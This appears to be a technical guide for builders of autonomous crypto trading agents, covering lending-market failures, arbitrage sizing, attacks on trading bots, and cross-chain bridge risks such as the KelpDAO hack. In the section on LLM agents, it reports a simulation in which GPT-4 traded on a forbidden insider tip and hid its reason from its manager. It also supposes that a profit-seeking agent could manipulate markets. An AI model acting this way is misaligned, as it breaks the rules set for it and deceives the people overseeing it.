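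Li and Xu estimate total losses at $256.4 million, of which holders of xUSD bore only $25.6 million. Depositors in markets that lent against xUSD lost $229.3 million. Contracts in those markets continued to value the token at its old price, so nobody could liquidate the loans. One market, on the Plume chain, had lent out all its deposits a week before the price moved. A single address connected to the protocol had borrowed $32 million there against xUSD that it had minted rather than bought. During the event, another $26.3 million in deposits arrived in markets that had already lent out everything. Li and Xu don't establish who sent the money or why, but an agent that moves funds to the highest rate would have made the same deposits.

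The Plume market now shows $1.12 billion in debt, of which $1.05 billion is interest that nobody will pay. Other figures understated losses. The largest loss Li and Xu found outside Morpho was in a vault on the Plasma chain that lent USDT0, a dollar token, against xUSD. On January 19, 2026, Trading Strategy's *TelosC Stream USDT0* still showed the vault of that name, which fits this description, with $90.7 million in deposits and no fall in its share price. The vault looked safe because the share price didn't yet reflect the loss. Another listing on the same site gave it a Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) of 16, which would be extraordinary for a real investment. That listing also rated the protocol's technical risk as "Negligible", though the rating concerns the lending software and not the quality of the loans.

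Some depositors lost money through a token they may never have checked. Elixir had lent Stream $68 million, about 65% of the backing for Elixir's dollar token, deUSD. A vault run by the curator MEV Capital had lent against a form of deUSD, and its depositors took a 3.6% loss on November 12, according to Threshold Network's *Elixir deUSD Morpho Vault Incident Postmortem November 2025* (2025). MEV Capital's vault on Arbitrum lost about 600,000 of its remaining 5 million USDC directly through xUSD. One depositor, Jeanrrr, wrote in *USDC Vault Loss MEV Capital* that utilisation had been below 90% and the collateral had looked fine. Threshold reports that Elixir has since paid most claims for deUSD.

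Vaults with no xUSD also ran short of cash, because people withdrew from any market that could still pay. *Market Report* (Del Zingaro and Alifierakis, 2025) describes two vaults run by the curator Gauntlet, where both writers work. For about six hours on November 4, less than 1% of deposits in these vaults could be withdrawn. Neither vault lost money, and over the next few days they paid 13.3% and 15% a year, up from averages of 8.1% and 9.3%. The report is promotional, but it shows that a jump in rates doesn't always mean a loss. Six hours could still have been too long for an agent that needed its USDC that morning to repay a loan elsewhere. Depositors of WETH, a tokenised form of ETH, had a similar problem at Aave in April 2026.

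### When automation feeds a failed market

In March 2026, someone used a stolen key to create 80 million unbacked units of USR, a dollar token issued by Resolv. USR's price collapsed, but some Morpho markets still valued it at a dollar, so anyone could buy it cheaply and borrow sound assets against it. *DeFi's Contagion Loop*, by Chaos Labs, reports that curators' automated allocation then sent more than $6 million into these markets, because the software responded to demand, preset limits and yields but did not account for why people were borrowing. Chaos Labs sells risk-management software and so may benefit from this explanation, but Pellicer's *The Resolv Hack* gives the same one for a loss of about $6 million at one Gauntlet vault.

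OAK Research's *The Resolv (USR) Hack* (2026) at first agreed, but its correction says that attackers forced deposits into the markets on the vaults' behalf, even after curators had set their deposit caps to zero. Li and Xu find that 93% of the borrowed money had not been in the markets a day before the trouble started. They also note that anyone can call Morpho's public allocator to move a vault's idle deposits into a market. Their figures don't show how much came in each way. Under both explanations, though, money moved from sound markets to failed ones, and a curator who had only stopped making new deposits was not necessarily safe.

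An agent can check some of this before it deposits. It can compare the price a market assigns to its collateral with the price elsewhere, keep its deposit well below the amount available for withdrawal, and add up a vault's limits for each market. Before the USR failure, one Gauntlet vault held $118.9 million and allowed up to $25 million in markets that fixed USR at a dollar, so a depositor could have worked out that at most 21% was exposed. The actual loss was 1.4%. The agent needs to repeat these checks because conditions change. For xUSD, Li and Xu's estimate from a snapshot of the Stream markets allowed for $3.76 million of borrowing, but actual borrowing was $33.3 million, mostly because of the new deposits. If a market's rate rises suddenly, the agent should therefore stop depositing until these checks have passed again.

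### Whether agents trade alike

Agents that read the same rates will often make the same move. Suppose a market holds $10 million and pays 5%, and a hundred agents move $100,000 each into it. Borrowers' interest is now split across twice the deposits, so the rate drops to 2.5% or less. Each agent has paid $40 to move and could now earn more elsewhere. A break-even calculation that assumes a constant rate is wrong for all of them at once.

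LLM agents might also buy and sell together. Wang and Saxena cite studies finding that different models' errors are correlated, and that ten LLM forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. They also saw three models from different developers (GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-3.5-Flash) sell their entire holdings on a fake headline. All three did the same on the false press release that cost the company Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. Running several models therefore gives an owner less independent judgment than it seems to.

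Wang and Saxena simulated a stock market with 400 agents that decide as these models do, and one fake headline crashed it in every run. The trading pause that American exchanges use for large stocks never started in 300 runs with the headline. With no attacker, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash the size of the 2010 flash crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. An automatic halt and hard loss limits outside the model removed both effects.

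In the main runs, each agent sold everything in one order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. Real owners choose different assets, limits and schedules, which would spread the selling out. A thousand agents that keep fixed portfolio weights would soften a crash by buying assets that have fallen, while the same number of trend-followers would make it worse. The Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could set off a market meltdown, but this is a forecast. The studies of correlation that Wang and Saxena review measure models' decisions, classify types of crash or simulate traders. They don't show how closely the trades of agents with real money are already correlated.

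## Arbitrage on one chain and between chains

In the earlier examples, arbitrage bots kept pushing pool prices back to the market price. A trading agent can do the same for profit. Each trade earns little, and the risk depends mostly on whether the buy and the sell fit into one transaction.

### How much to trade

In the pool with 1,000 ETH and 2.5 million USDC, the price is 2,500 USDC per ETH. Suppose ETH sells for 2,525 USDC in a large market elsewhere. Buying ETH raises the pool's price, so the agent should stop when that price reaches 2,525. Because x · y = k, the pool's price is proportional to the square of its USDC reserve. If R is the reserve before the trade and p is the ratio of the outside price to the pool's starting price, here 1.01, the agent has to raise the reserve by a factor of √p. It therefore pays in (√p − 1)R, or 12,469 USDC.

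At the higher price, the ETH it receives is worth √p(√p − 1)R. Subtracting the cost leaves a profit of (√p − 1)²R, which is about $62.

Öz and colleagues use the same two formulas and assume that trading is free. A pool that charges 0.3% applies only 99.7% of the payment to the purchase. With that fee, the best trade is (√(0.997p) − 1)R ÷ 0.997, or 8,724 USDC, and the profit is (√(0.997p) − 1)²R ÷ 0.997, or about $30. An agent that ignored the fee when choosing its trade size would trade more and earn only $25.

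| Price gap | Best trade, no fee | Profit | Best trade, 0.3% fee | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6,242 USDC | $16 | 2,487 USDC | $2 |
| 1% | 12,469 USDC | $62 | 8,724 USDC | $30 |
| 2% | 24,876 USDC | $248 | 21,150 USDC | $178 |

The agent has to pay for gas and any fee in the market where it sells, so small price gaps are rarely worth trading. An agent that needs a $10 profit has to wait for a larger gap or find a deeper pool.

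### What atomic execution protects against

If both markets are on the same chain, the agent can make both trades in one atomic transaction. Its contract cancels the whole transaction if its USDC balance hasn't grown by the end, so a price change since the agent spotted the gap can't turn the trade into a loss. A flash loan can supply the 8,724 USDC, so the agent needs little capital of its own.

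It can still lose gas on failed attempts. *Remeasuring the Arbitrage and Sandwich Attacks of Maximal Extractable Value in Ethereum* (2024) found that fewer than 40% of attempts sent through the public queue succeeded. At 40%, each success comes with 1.5 failures on average, so if a failure costs $4, the failures use up $6 of the $30. Private submission avoids fees on failed trades, which made some previously unprofitable opportunities worth taking. Bots that spot the same gap also reduce the profit by bidding against each other for a place in the block.

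### How thieves rob arbitrage bots

Thieves have exploited two limits of the check at the end of an atomic trade. The check protects only what it measures, and it works only if the purchase and the sale are in the same transaction.

The simplest trap is a token that people can buy but not resell. Whoever writes a token's contract can make it reject sales or take most of the proceeds as a fee. The token's pool may still quote an attractive price, which rises as victims buy. An atomic arbitrage is safe because the failed sale undoes the purchase, but an agent that buys in one transaction and sells in another is stuck with the token. Simulating a sale first catches crude traps, but the issuer may be able to turn on the restriction later, so a fixed list of permitted tokens is safer.

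Other traps target bots that copy profitable pending transactions. Such a bot replaces the sender's address with its own and pays a higher fee to go first. A thief can send a transaction to a contract that pays only the thief and takes money from anyone else who makes the same call. The contract can also behave differently from one block to the next, so a copy that made a profit in simulation may lose money when it executes.

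JaredFromSubway, a rule-based bot known for sandwich attacks, lost about $7.5 million to an attacker on June 20, 2026. According to Blockaid's *The Predator Becomes the Prey*, the attacker created 66 tokens with names such as "Wrapped Ether" and set up pools in which trading them looked profitable. To trade there, the bot gave the attacker's contracts allowances to spend its real tokens. The early trades were profitable, and in one the bot put in about 0.602 WETH and got back about 0.603. The allowances grew from 0.007 WETH to about 92 WETH per contract, over 423 approvals in 42 transactions. The attacker then used all the allowances in one transaction, taking 1,474.58 WETH and $4.9 million in dollar stablecoins.

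Torpey (2026) explains in *Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot 'Jaredfromsubway' Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M* that the attacker let the first trades use up their allowances, which made them look harmless, and later introduced trades that left some allowance unused. The bot's balance rose each time, so a balance check would have passed every trade. The contract should also have reset each allowance to zero before the transaction ended. BlockSec, another security firm, likewise blames the way the bot managed its approvals, but puts the loss at about $15 million. The tokens Blockaid lists from the final transaction add up to the lower figure of $7.5 million.

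Blockaid sells a service that checks transactions before they are signed, and claims it would have blocked the first of these approvals. It reports flagging the contracts before the final theft but doesn't show that it had flagged them before the first approval.

Some bots are vulnerable because their own contracts are badly guarded. Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2025), in *Insecurity Through Obscurity*, examined 6,554 Ethereum bot contracts whose owners had not published the source code. Their software flagged 1,046 of them, or 16%, as letting outsiders take tokens. It produced working attacks on 394, with potential losses of $10.6 million. The team tested these attacks only on a private copy of the chain. They also found 104 real attacks that had cost bots about $2.76 million, an average of $26,500 each.

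Some of the contracts didn't check who was calling them, and their owners relied on scrambled code to hide this. Others checked which account had started the transaction, but not which contract made the call. An attacker could lure such a bot into trading with a malicious contract, which then called the bot's own contract and took its tokens. The call passed the check because the bot's owner had started the transaction. Checking the immediate caller prevents this, and regularly moving profits to another wallet limits how much an attacker can take.

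### The Peraire-Bueno case

A bot can also lose money through the system that assembles blocks. A sandwich can't be a single transaction, because the victim's trade has to come between the bot's purchase and its sale. The bot sends a bundle, a group of transactions that a block builder agrees to include together in a set order. The blockchain ensures that a single transaction either executes completely or has no effect, but a bundle has this protection only if the builder and everyone who handles the block afterwards keep to the agreement.

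In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from sandwich bots in about 12 seconds. They ran an Ethereum validator, one of the computers that take turns proposing blocks. Validators usually get their blocks from builders through a relay, which is supposed to keep a block's contents secret until the validator commits to it by signing its header, a short summary of the block. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes how the brothers sent eight bait transactions for the bots to sandwich. Their validator then signed a header with two important fields set to zero. The relay didn't check those fields and released the block's contents, so the brothers could replace some of the transactions with their own. In one example prosecutors showed at trial, a bot paid $2.3 million in USDC for Shiba Inu tokens worth $8.25.

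Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025 because the jury couldn't agree on a verdict (Bloomberg, *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict*, 2025). Prosecutors asked for a new trial, but on November 16, 2026, Clarke acquitted the brothers of wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. She ordered the case closed, so there will be no retrial.

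Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the person or system receiving it. Clarke found that the false fields had not affected what the relay did. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that she described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". But she ruled only on whether the evidence proved these charges, not on whether the brothers' conduct was right or broke some other law. The acquittal therefore doesn't make such schemes legal, but after it, an owner whose bot loses money this way has little reason to count on a fraud prosecution.

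Attackers can also abuse builders' own services. *Remeasuring* counts $620,000 taken by exploiting arrangements that let bots trade directly after a user's order. An arbitrage that buys and sells within one transaction avoids the risk of a bundle being broken up, but a competitor can still reach the price gap first.

### Fake trading agents

Some "AI trading bots" are malware made to steal from the people who install them. Between April and June 2026, HP's security researchers found a campaign that used a website for an agent that supposedly traded crypto around the clock. Pogorelec (2026), in *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords*, reports that the download contained a genuine Microsoft-signed program, which Windows trusted, and a malicious file that the program loaded. The malware looked for seven browser wallets, including MetaMask and Coinbase Wallet, and replaced them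 with copies that sent the user's password to the attackers. The spending limits from the earlier sections don't help here, because the thief gets the owner's own wallet rather than a restricted agent key.

Other scammers publish the code of a supposed arbitrage contract and persuade victims to deploy it and fund it with ETH, which the contract sends to the scammer. The victim may not install any software, in which case antivirus software has nothing to detect.

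In the example pool above, a 1% gap pays about $30, once, to whoever trades first. If a seller had a bot that reliably found such gaps, every new customer would compete for the same $30. A promise of steady daily returns from arbitrage, open to anyone who pays, is therefore a strong sign of fraud.

### Holding funds on both chains or using a bridge

No transaction can currently make an agent's purchase on Base depend on its sale on Arbitrum. An agent that trades between chains can keep funds on both and trade on each at nearly the same time, or it can buy ETH on one chain, send it over a bridge and sell it on arrival. Öz and colleagues call the first method inventory arbitrage and the second bridge arbitrage.

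An agent that keeps inventory on both chains might hold 10,000 USDC on Base and 4 ETH on Arbitrum. When ETH is cheaper on Base, it buys 3.47 ETH there for 8,724 USDC and sells the same amount on Arbitrum for 8,754. It still owns 4 ETH in total, but most of it is now on Base, the wrong chain for repeating the trade. The agent has to move funds back or wait for a gap in the opposite direction, but it doesn't need to hurry because the profit is already made.

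Öz and colleagues' model compares the cost of the two methods. It assumes that ETH is expected to earn less than a safe investment, by a rate μ that is negative. If bridging takes a time Δ, the expected profit falls from (√p − 1)²R to (√p · e^(μΔ/2) − 1)²R, because the ETH is expected to lose a little value on the way. With inventory, the trader bears the same kind of loss while waiting for an opportunity. If opportunities arrive at an average rate λ, the expected cost per unit traded is −μ/λ. The trader should hold inventory if

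(−μ/λ)(1 − 1/√p) < (√p − 1)² − (√p · e^(μΔ/2) − 1)².

For a transfer of a few minutes, holding inventory costs less than bridging if the average wait between opportunities is shorter than p times the bridging time. With a 1% gap (p = 1.01) and a transfer of 242 seconds, the average wait must be under about 244 seconds. This is because the trader who holds inventory and the trader who bridges both incur a cost for holding ETH, and that cost is lower for whoever holds it for less time.

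The rule often makes bridging look better than it is. The model assumes the second market is so large that other arbitrageurs don't affect its price. If the second market is a small pool with an inflated price, a competitor can sell there while the agent's ETH is in transit and close the price gap before the ETH arrives. The model also leaves out fees and assumes the trader is indifferent to risk.

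### What studies of cross-chain trades have found

Öz and colleagues identified 242,535 arbitrages that took place on nine chains between September 2023 and August 2024. Traders used inventory in 66.96% of them. The median time between the two trades was 9 seconds with inventory and 242 seconds with a bridge. The median transfer took 162 seconds over a third-party bridge and 1,030 seconds over a native bridge, which a chain's own developers build to connect it to Ethereum.

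Net profits came to $8.65 million, or about $36 per trade. Five of the 9,064 addresses involved made more than half of the trades. The largest address's share of daily volume rose from 20.3% to 39.7% after an Ethereum upgrade in March 2024 cut fees on layer-2 chains, so lower fees did little to open the market to other traders. Flash loans can't span two chains, so a trader needs capital on several chains as well as fast software.

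The figures don't measure how often cross-chain arbitrage fails, because a pair of trades counted as arbitrage only if it made a profit before costs. This leaves out traders who sold at a loss or never completed the sale. The method probably also overstates the share of inventory trades. For pairs such as ETH and USDC, Öz and colleagues counted only trades completed within 12 seconds, which rules out nearly every bridge. They chose that limit because centralised exchanges usually close price gaps in these pairs quickly.

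Longer routes seem to be rare. Mancino, Sevim and Saguillo Gonzalez (2025), in *Bunny Hops and Blockchain Stops*, searched the same twelve months on 12 chains for arbitrages with three or more trades connected by bridges. They found ten, of which six made money. The eight with three trades took 434 seconds on average. The best earned $264, the worst lost $255, and all ten together made about $78 before gas. The search allowed at most five minutes between steps, so it missed slower routes.

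These studies describe a market more than two years old. *When AI Agents Meet MEV* (Ye, Xu and Wu, 2026) has newer data, but it covers prices, not completed arbitrages. From 23,000 swaps in February and March 2026, it calculates that the price of ETH differed by an average of 0.044% between Ethereum and Arbitrum, and 0.013% between Arbitrum and Base. The Ethereum swaps all come from a single day, so the first average could be quite different in a volatile week.

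A price gap of 0.013% is worth only $1.30 on a $10,000 trade. Ye and colleagues report that trades of this size between layer-2 chains would be viable 63% of the time using CCTP, Circle's system for moving USDC. But their cost formula includes only gas and bridge fees, not the fees that pools charge for swaps. Even at 0.01%, the lowest pool fee in their data, two swaps would cost $2. An agent that used this result to decide when to trade could lose money on trades that Ye and colleagues count as viable.

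### Price risk in transit

While the ETH is on a bridge, its price can move. If ETH has a yearly volatility of 80%, one standard deviation of its price change over t seconds is 80% × √(t ÷ 31,536,000), where 31,536,000 is the number of seconds in a year. The table applies this to the 3.47 ETH from the example, worth $8,754 at the higher price. The last column gives the chance that a fall in price wipes out the $30 profit, before gas and bridge fees.

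| Time between purchase and sale | One standard deviation | In dollars | Chance of losing the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 0.04% | $4 | Almost zero |
| 242 seconds | 0.22% | $19 | 6% |
| 1,030 seconds | 0.46% | $40 | 22% |

The price is about as likely to rise as to fall, so these gains and losses should roughly cancel out over many trades. But the calculation assumes normally distributed price changes, and crypto prices make large jumps more often than a normal distribution predicts. Volatility also tends to be high when arbitrage is most tempting. Öz and colleagues found more cross-chain arbitrage on days when ETH's price was more volatile, with a correlation of 0.42.

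Holding inventory avoids most of the transit risk but exposes the owner to ETH's price all the time. A one-standard-deviation daily price move changes the value of 3.47 ETH by about $367, or twelve times the profit on the trade. Öz and colleagues don't deduct this risk from their profit figures. An owner who wants to hold ETH anyway takes on no extra risk, while one who doesn't can offset the price risk with futures, at a further cost.

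Ye and colleagues suggest making trades smaller as risk grows. In their formula, the best trade size is proportional to the expected price gap and inversely proportional to the variance of the price on arrival. Variance grows with time, so a trade whose transfer takes 1,030 seconds should be less than a quarter the size of one whose transfer takes 242 seconds. The developer also has to set a number for how strongly the agent avoids risk. If it is zero, the formula gives an unlimited trade size. Since the formula doesn't include slippage, the agent should also never exceed the size calculated earlier from the pool's reserves.

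A bridge transfer can also reveal the agent's plan. Other traders can see the transfer on the first chain and, if they have watched the agent before, guess that it will sell ETH on the second. They can then sell before the transfer finishes. In Ye and colleagues' simulations, moderate random changes to an agent's behavior cut its exposure to such attacks by more than half and reduced profits only modestly. Because both the agents and the attackers were simulated, the size of the benefit in a real market is uncertain.

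### When the second trade fails

Suppose the agent buys 3.47 ETH on Base for 8,724 USDC and then tries to sell the same amount on Arbitrum for at least 8,740 USDC. Competitors have already pushed the price there down from 2,525 to 2,505 USDC per ETH, so the contract cancels the sale. The purchase on Base still stands, and the agent now owns 3.47 ETH more than it intended.

The agent can accept the lower price on Arbitrum and lose about $39. If it used inventory, the ETH it bought is still on Base, and it can sell that ETH back to the same pool. If nobody else has traded there, it gets about 8,671 USDC and loses $52, because it pays the pool's fee twice. If it used a bridge, it would have to send the ETH back first, which adds cost and time in transit.

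Waiting for a better price costs nothing at first, but it exposes the agent to changes in the price of ETH, and one standard deviation over an hour is about $74. The agent can reduce that risk by holding a short futures position for the same amount of ETH until it finds a buyer. It may also be able to keep the ETH if the owner's target portfolio has room for it, which would make the failed arbitrage an ordinary purchase at a slightly bad time.

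With a strict slippage limit, an agent loses at most the gas fee if an atomic trade fails, but in a cross-chain trade, a strict limit on the sale can leave it holding the asset while the price keeps falling. The owner should decide in advance how the agent gets out, for example by selling at the best available price after two minutes if the expected loss is under $100, and otherwise alerting a person. Ordinary code should carry out this rule and block new arbitrages until the unfinished one is closed. Without that block, a faulty connection to Arbitrum could lead the agent to buy on Base repeatedly without selling.

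### How LLM agents have traded

An LLM is poorly suited to the fastest part of arbitrage. Arbitrum produces a block about every quarter of a second, so a model that takes two seconds to answer is eight blocks behind. Code can also calculate the best trade size exactly. An LLM is more useful for slower decisions, such as which tokens and chains to watch.

The best-known public contest with real money, Alpha Arena, tested directional trading rather than arbitrage. The company Nof1 ran it in October and November 2025, giving six models $10,000 each to trade crypto futures for a little over two weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The other four lost between roughly 30% and 63%, with GPT-5 last. Each model had only one account and could trade with leverage, so the ranking may reflect luck more than skill. All six models are now old.

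Larger deployments don't settle the question. The DX Terminal Pro vaults traded only memecoins, so their results are weak evidence about arbitrage in ETH. A good return in one of the wallets that Yu and colleagues examined might come from a person's trades rather than an agent's.

Profit is also a risky goal to give an agent without further rules. Mao and colleagues treat market manipulation as one of five main groups of threats from autonomous financial agents. An agent judged only by its account balance could start manipulating markets without being told to, because manipulation can be profitable. For example, if a lender takes its price for a thinly traded token from a single pool, an agent that already holds the token could buy more there, borrow against the inflated value and never repay.

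The experimental evidence on this involves behavior closer to insider trading than to manipulation. In a 2023 simulation by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, GPT-4 managed a stock portfolio under pressure to improve its results and received a tip about an unannounced merger. It usually traded on the tip, although it had been told this was forbidden, and then hid the real reason from its manager. The study used an old model and no real money, so it shows that such behavior is possible but not how often today's trading agents would do it.

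An owner can use code to block the most obvious kinds of manipulation. The software can require a matching sale for every arbitrage purchase, forbid trades between the owner's accounts, and forbid borrowing against a token the agent has recently bought. It can also cap each trade at 1% of the pool's reserve, which limits the price change to about 2%. This cap would hardly affect honest arbitrage in the example pool, where even a 2% price gap calls for a trade of less than 1% of the reserve.

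## Choosing a bridge and sending assets across it

A bridge transfer can arrive late, arrive as a token with no assets backing it, or never arrive. The timings in the last section don't account for transfers that never arrive. To judge these risks, an agent must know how the bridge delivers tokens and who tells the bridge what happened on the other chain.

### Three ways to deliver a token

*Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026), a study of bridge thefts, distinguishes three bridge designs. Suppose the agent wants to move 3,000 USDC from Ethereum to Base. A lock-and-mint bridge locks the USDC in an escrow contract on Ethereum and mints (creates) 3,000 copies on Base. Whoever later burns (destroys) the copies gets the originals back. In a burn-and-re-mint transfer, which Circle's CCTP uses for USDC, the token's contract destroys the 3,000 USDC on Ethereum and creates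 3,000 new ones on Base, so there is no escrow for a thief to empty. In the third design, a pool or a professional trader known as a solver pays the agent with USDC already held on Base and later collects the agent's deposit on Ethereum.

| Design | What the agent receives | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and mint | A copy that the escrow has to back | The escrow and everyone who can release funds from it, for as long as the agent holds the copy |
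| Burn and re-mint | The issuer's own token | The issuer and the parties that confirm burns |
| Payment from funds already there | Usually a token already in use on that chain | A payer with enough money, and a refund if nobody pays |

How long the agent holds a copy matters more than how long the transfer takes. Suppose, for illustration, that a bridge has a 2% chance of losing its whole escrow each year. Holding $10,000 of its copies for a year has an expected loss of $200. If the agent swaps the copies for another token after 242 seconds, the expected loss is less than a cent. An arbitrage agent can therefore accept a bridge that would be a poor choice for a portfolio's long-term holdings.

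With the third design, the agent is done once it receives its money, and the payer takes the risk of not being repaid. Thieves can also rob the payer. In October 2025, they took about $11 million from Garden Finance, where a single key controlled a solver's payouts.

### Who reports what happened on the other chain

The contract that creates or releases tokens on Base can't directly verify that a deposit took place on Ethereum. *Understanding Verification Vulnerabilities in Cross-chain Bridges* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of evidence that bridges use.

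Many bridges rely on a committee whose members sign a message when they see a deposit on the source chain, and the destination contract counts the signatures. A light client is a contract that checks the source chain's block headers and a proof that a block contains the deposit. A zero-knowledge bridge does similar checking off-chain and sends a short mathematical proof of the result. An optimistic bridge accepts a message unless somebody successfully challenges it within a set period, which makes transfers slow.

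Committees are the easiest to understand. They are also the easiest to corrupt, because anyone who controls enough members can approve a deposit that never happened. Light clients and proofs remove that risk but depend on more complicated code, which may have bugs. They also don't help if one person holds a key that can replace the code.

### Finality and reversed deposits

A blockchain can drop a recent block if the network settles on a different version of its history, so a bridge that pays out too early can lose money. For example, suppose an attacker deposits 100 ETH, the bridge pays out 100 ETH on another chain after a single block, and the source chain then drops that block. If the attacker gets a conflicting transaction into the new history, they keep both the original 100 ETH and the payout.

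The bridge's design determines who loses money. In a lock-and-mint bridge, everyone who holds copies now shares an escrow that is 100 ETH short. In the third design, the pool or solver that paid too early bears the loss.

Bridges avoid this by waiting before they pay out. Ahmadvand and colleagues give their top score to a bridge with a suitable waiting rule for each source chain, such as 12 blocks or full finality on Ethereum. Twelve blocks take 2.4 minutes, while full finality normally takes about 13 minutes. A chain that makes every block final at once needs only one block. Ahmadvand and colleagues also ask whether the bridge can cancel a payout if the deposit disappears before the money is sent.

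An honest agent's deposit can also be reversed. If that happens before the bridge acts, the USDC is back in the agent's wallet and nothing will arrive on Base. But the network often includes the same transaction again in a later block, so the agent shouldn't treat the money as free to spend until the deposit is final or can no longer go through. It can no longer go through once another transaction with the same sequence number from the same wallet is final.

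### What 72 incidents show

Ahmadvand and colleagues collected 72 bridge incidents from June 2021 to July 2026, with reported losses of $3.52 billion. Seven caused no losses because researchers found the flaw first or someone stopped the attack. They distinguish code bugs, where the software allowed an action it should have rejected, from setup failures, where the software worked as written but the attacker obtained keys or misled the signers.

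| Cause | Incidents | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| Code bug | 43 | $1,933.1 million |
| Attackers controlled enough signing keys | 11 | $1,095.0 million |
| Signers accepted a false event | 7 | $317.6 million |
| Someone stole or misused an administrator's key | 10 | $175.7 million |
| Hijacked website | 1 | $0.2 million |

Attackers can rob a bridge by exploiting a bug in its code or by obtaining its signers' keys, and both happened in 2022. At Wormhole, the keys were safe, but a bug in the signature check let an attacker create tokens without valid signatures and steal $320 million. At Ronin, the contract correctly required five of nine signatures, but the attacker had five of the keys and stole $540 million.

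Since 2023, setup failures have caused 88% of reported losses, or 82% if the KelpDAO attack, the largest recent case, is excluded. But code bugs have caused more incidents, 25 compared with 20, and 15 of those 25 came in the first seven months of 2026. An owner therefore has reason to check for both, and a code audit covers only the bugs.

The study scores a bridge on 26 questions based on these failures. The questions cover who holds its keys, how its contracts approve a release, which limits apply, and how its signers get information about the other chain. Each answer gets one to five points. Some serious weaknesses trigger a "hard cap" that reduces the total score to one, regardless of the other answers.

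| Hard cap | What triggers it | Set-up failures it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum | Half the signers or fewer can approve a release, or one party controls too many of them | 17 |
| Authority | A weakly protected key can replace the code or move funds with less than an hour's delay | 11 |
| Backing | The bridge can create tokens without a verified message or without enough locked funds | 7 |
| Provenance | Signers depend on one data provider, accept events they can't tie to the source chain, or carry on when a check fails | 6 |
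| Authenticity | The published source code is missing or doesn't match what runs | 0 |

Of the 29 set-up failures, 28 fall under at least one cap, and some fall under several. In 21 of the 29, the weakness was visible in blockchain data before the attack. Those 21 account for $1.34 billion of the $1.59 billion lost to set-up failures. The other eight involved things a blockchain doesn't record, such as how an operator stored its keys.

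These results are weaker evidence about future hacks. Ahmadvand and colleagues wrote the caps after studying the hacks they tested them on, so a close fit was expected. They also didn't score a comparison group of bridges that have never been hacked, so it's unknown how many sound bridges would fail. Their claim that better controls would have cut losses 105-fold comes from a model that assumes a strict rate limit and an emergency stop within an hour. With looser settings, the model gives an 18-fold reduction.

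The three work for the Monad Foundation, which supports a blockchain, and they applied the score to 37 tokens listed on it. They therefore have an interest in presenting bridge risk as measurable and manageable, though the loss figures come from public records. The rubric also doesn't yet have suitable caps for light-client, optimistic and solver bridges.

Wang and colleagues read 588 audit reports on 36 bridge projects and classed 1,482 of the 6,069 findings as flaws in how a bridge verifies data from another chain. Nearly half of these, 705, were failures to reject malformed or unsupported input. Others let someone use a message twice, or failed to tie a message to its sender or destination. Auditors often reported these flaws before anyone could exploit them, so the counts show which mistakes developers make, not which ones cost the most money.

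The two studies also give an owner better grounds for letting an agent look up a bridge's settings than for letting it decide that the bridge's code is safe. Wang and colleagues asked four language models to identify the flaws in bridge code. The best scored 51.2% on a measure that penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms, and only two beat the 29.3% that a program would get by reporting every type of flaw every time. Ahmadvand and colleagues had an agent read bridges' settings and cite a recorded blockchain query for each fact. Its answers matched those of the team's conventional software 94.6% of the time. The two tests aren't directly comparable, and the second measures only agreement with the team's own software, which may be wrong.

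### The KelpDAO attack

KelpDAO issues the staking token rsETH. Its bridge locked rsETH in a contract on Ethereum and minted copies on other chains. The bridge used LayerZero to carry messages between chains. LayerZero lets each application choose its own verifiers. Messages from Unichain, a layer-2 chain, to Ethereum needed approval from only one verifier, which the company behind LayerZero ran.

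LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), which two security firms helped to prepare, attributes the attack to North Korean hackers and describes how it developed.

1. On March 6, 2026, the attackers tricked a LayerZero developer into downloading malicious code, which eventually gave them access to the company's cloud systems.
2. By April 18, they had tampered with two of the servers that supplied the verifier with blockchain data. The servers gave false answers to the verifier and correct ones to LayerZero's monitoring tools.
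3. At 16:30 UTC that day, they began flooding outside data providers with traffic, so that the verifier fell back on the two compromised servers.
4. The verifier then signed a message from Unichain that nobody there had sent. Its signing keys were never stolen.
5. At 17:35 UTC, KelpDAO's contract on Ethereum accepted the message and released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

A genuine message would have followed the burning of 116,500 copies of rsETH on Unichain, but Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) found no such burn. Messages on the route are numbered consecutively, and Ethereum had accepted number 308 when the last message Unichain had sent was number 307. The escrow fell from 116,723 rsETH to 223. Waiting for finality didn't help, because the false data showed a deposit that was already final.

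KelpDAO paused its main contracts at 18:21, about 46 minutes after the theft, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026). The verifier had also signed a second message, for another 40,000 rsETH, which the attacker tried and failed to deliver at 18:26 and 18:28. The Block says the pause blocked it, while Aave says KelpDAO had frozen the receiving address. The attacker had meanwhile used most of the stolen rsETH as collateral for loans at Aave, which exposed Aave to bad debt.

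LayerZero and KelpDAO blamed each other. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the next day, said that KelpDAO had chosen a single verifier against advice and that the protocol had worked as intended. According to The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit* (2026), KelpDAO replied that a single verifier was LayerZero's documented default and that LayerZero had confirmed it as appropriate. LayerZero later apologised for letting its verifier act alone on high-value transfers, according to The Defiant's *LayerZero Admits Mistake in 1/1 DVN Setup Tied to $292M Kelp Hack*. But LayerZero's May report adds that the route had once required two verifiers and that KelpDAO had reduced this to one.

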